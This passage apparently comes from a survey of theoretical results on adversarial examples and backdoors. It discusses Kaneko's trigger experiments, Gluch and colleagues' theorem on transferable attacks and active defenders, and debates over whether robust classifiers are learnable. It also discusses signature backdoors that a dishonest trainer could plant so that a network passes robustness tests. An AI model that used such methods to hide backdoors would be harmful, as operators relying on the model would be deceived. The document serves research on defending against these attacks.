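The second rule resembles a lattice problem that cryptographers consider hard in high dimensions, but dimension 16 is far below cryptographic size. Kaneko attributes the failure to the limits of gradient-based training, so the experiment doesn't test cryptographic hardness. The models did memorize many of the attacker's training examples, reaching 82–87% accuracy on them. An attacker might therefore still be able to use those triggers, though a defender could block each one once it was known.

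Another experiment tested a defender who was not given labels. The backdoor responded only to inputs that contained all of k secret strings. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers and labeled them by observing the model. For one or two strings, the defender needed as many examples as with the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many. For ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

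### Attackers and defenders of different sizes

Gluch and colleagues study when a transferable attack exists, meaning one attack that can fool every defender up to a given size without access to the defenders' models. Their either-or theorem, described earlier for circuits of size about S and √S, applies to tasks with two labels and assumes that a circuit of size √S/(4 log S) can learn the task.

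That assumption is restrictive at practical sizes. If S is 2^73, the learner may have only about 330 million gates, taking the logarithm to base 2. The 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10 contain 1.2 billion bits, so the learner could not read them all. If learning the task takes 2^50 gates, S has to be about 2^118. The theorem then guarantees only an attack or a defense that nobody could run, though a smaller one may exist.

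The theorem is also asymptotic in the input length n. If its assumptions hold for all sufficiently large n, then either the attack or the defense works for at least half of all input lengths, in a limiting sense. The theorem as stated therefore doesn't establish which one works for a classifier with one fixed input length. The proof is more useful because it produces an attack or a defense for each n at which the assumptions hold.

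The current version of the paper adds generative tasks, in which a question can have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues construct one such task from a long calculation that running steps in parallel cannot speed up much. Each question has a level ℓ, the number of steps completed so far. A valid answer must continue the calculation to at least level ℓ + √ℓ and include a proof that the steps are correct. Half the questions are encrypted, which hides their level.

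A model that the defender publishes in advance can't carry a calculation much further than its training did. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it as new questions until it fails, then submits the failing question in encrypted form so that the defender can't recognize it as unusual. An active defender, which computes after seeing the question, avoids this by continuing the calculation from the point reached in the question.

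Under strong cryptographic assumptions, an active defender that trains with about S gates and uses √S × poly(n) gates to answer each question withstands attackers of size about S. Here poly(n) is an unstated polynomial. No published model trained with that budget withstands even much smaller attackers. There is also no transferable attack of size about S, so no version of the either-or theorem holds for this task when the size gap is slightly less than quadratic.

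The unstated polynomial could remove the advantage at practical sizes. Suppose S is 2^73 and n is 1,000. Each answer takes about 2^66 gates if the polynomial is n³, but about 2^76 if it is n⁴, which is more than the entire training budget.

Gluch and colleagues connect the result to experiments in which language models became more robust when they reasoned for longer. They acknowledge that their active defender answers without using the published model, so it represents a separate calculation rather than a model that reasons for longer. They also cite Croce and colleagues, who tested image defenses that adapt to each input and found that none improved on fixed ones. The theorem proves that computing after seeing the input can help, but it is weak evidence that doing so helps in existing systems.

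### Warnings or artificial constructions?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn suggest that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable result of limited computing power. They think the most important open question is whether their result extends to natural data, which is difficult to answer because nobody agrees on what a natural distribution of images looks like.

Degwekar and colleagues are more optimistic. They prove that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, then the task provides a one-way function. They would be surprised if ordinary image classification provided one. They therefore suggest that whenever robust classifiers exist for a natural task, efficient algorithms for learning them also exist, but researchers have not yet found them.

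Their argument relies, as they point out, on a strong definition of hardness, which requires a single efficient attack to reduce every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Classifying photographs is not that hard, at least for small perturbations. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%. But a task could allow efficient learners to reach 50% or 75% robust accuracy and still make 95% infeasible. The theorem doesn't show that such a task would provide a one-way function, so the optimistic argument doesn't rule it out.

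The backdoor results apply beyond artificial tasks, because the signature backdoor works for any classifier whose inputs are long enough. They require a dishonest trainer, so they are not evidence that honestly trained networks contain hidden weaknesses. They are a realistic warning for operators who get a network from someone they don't trust, because a network could pass every robustness test and still contain a backdoor.
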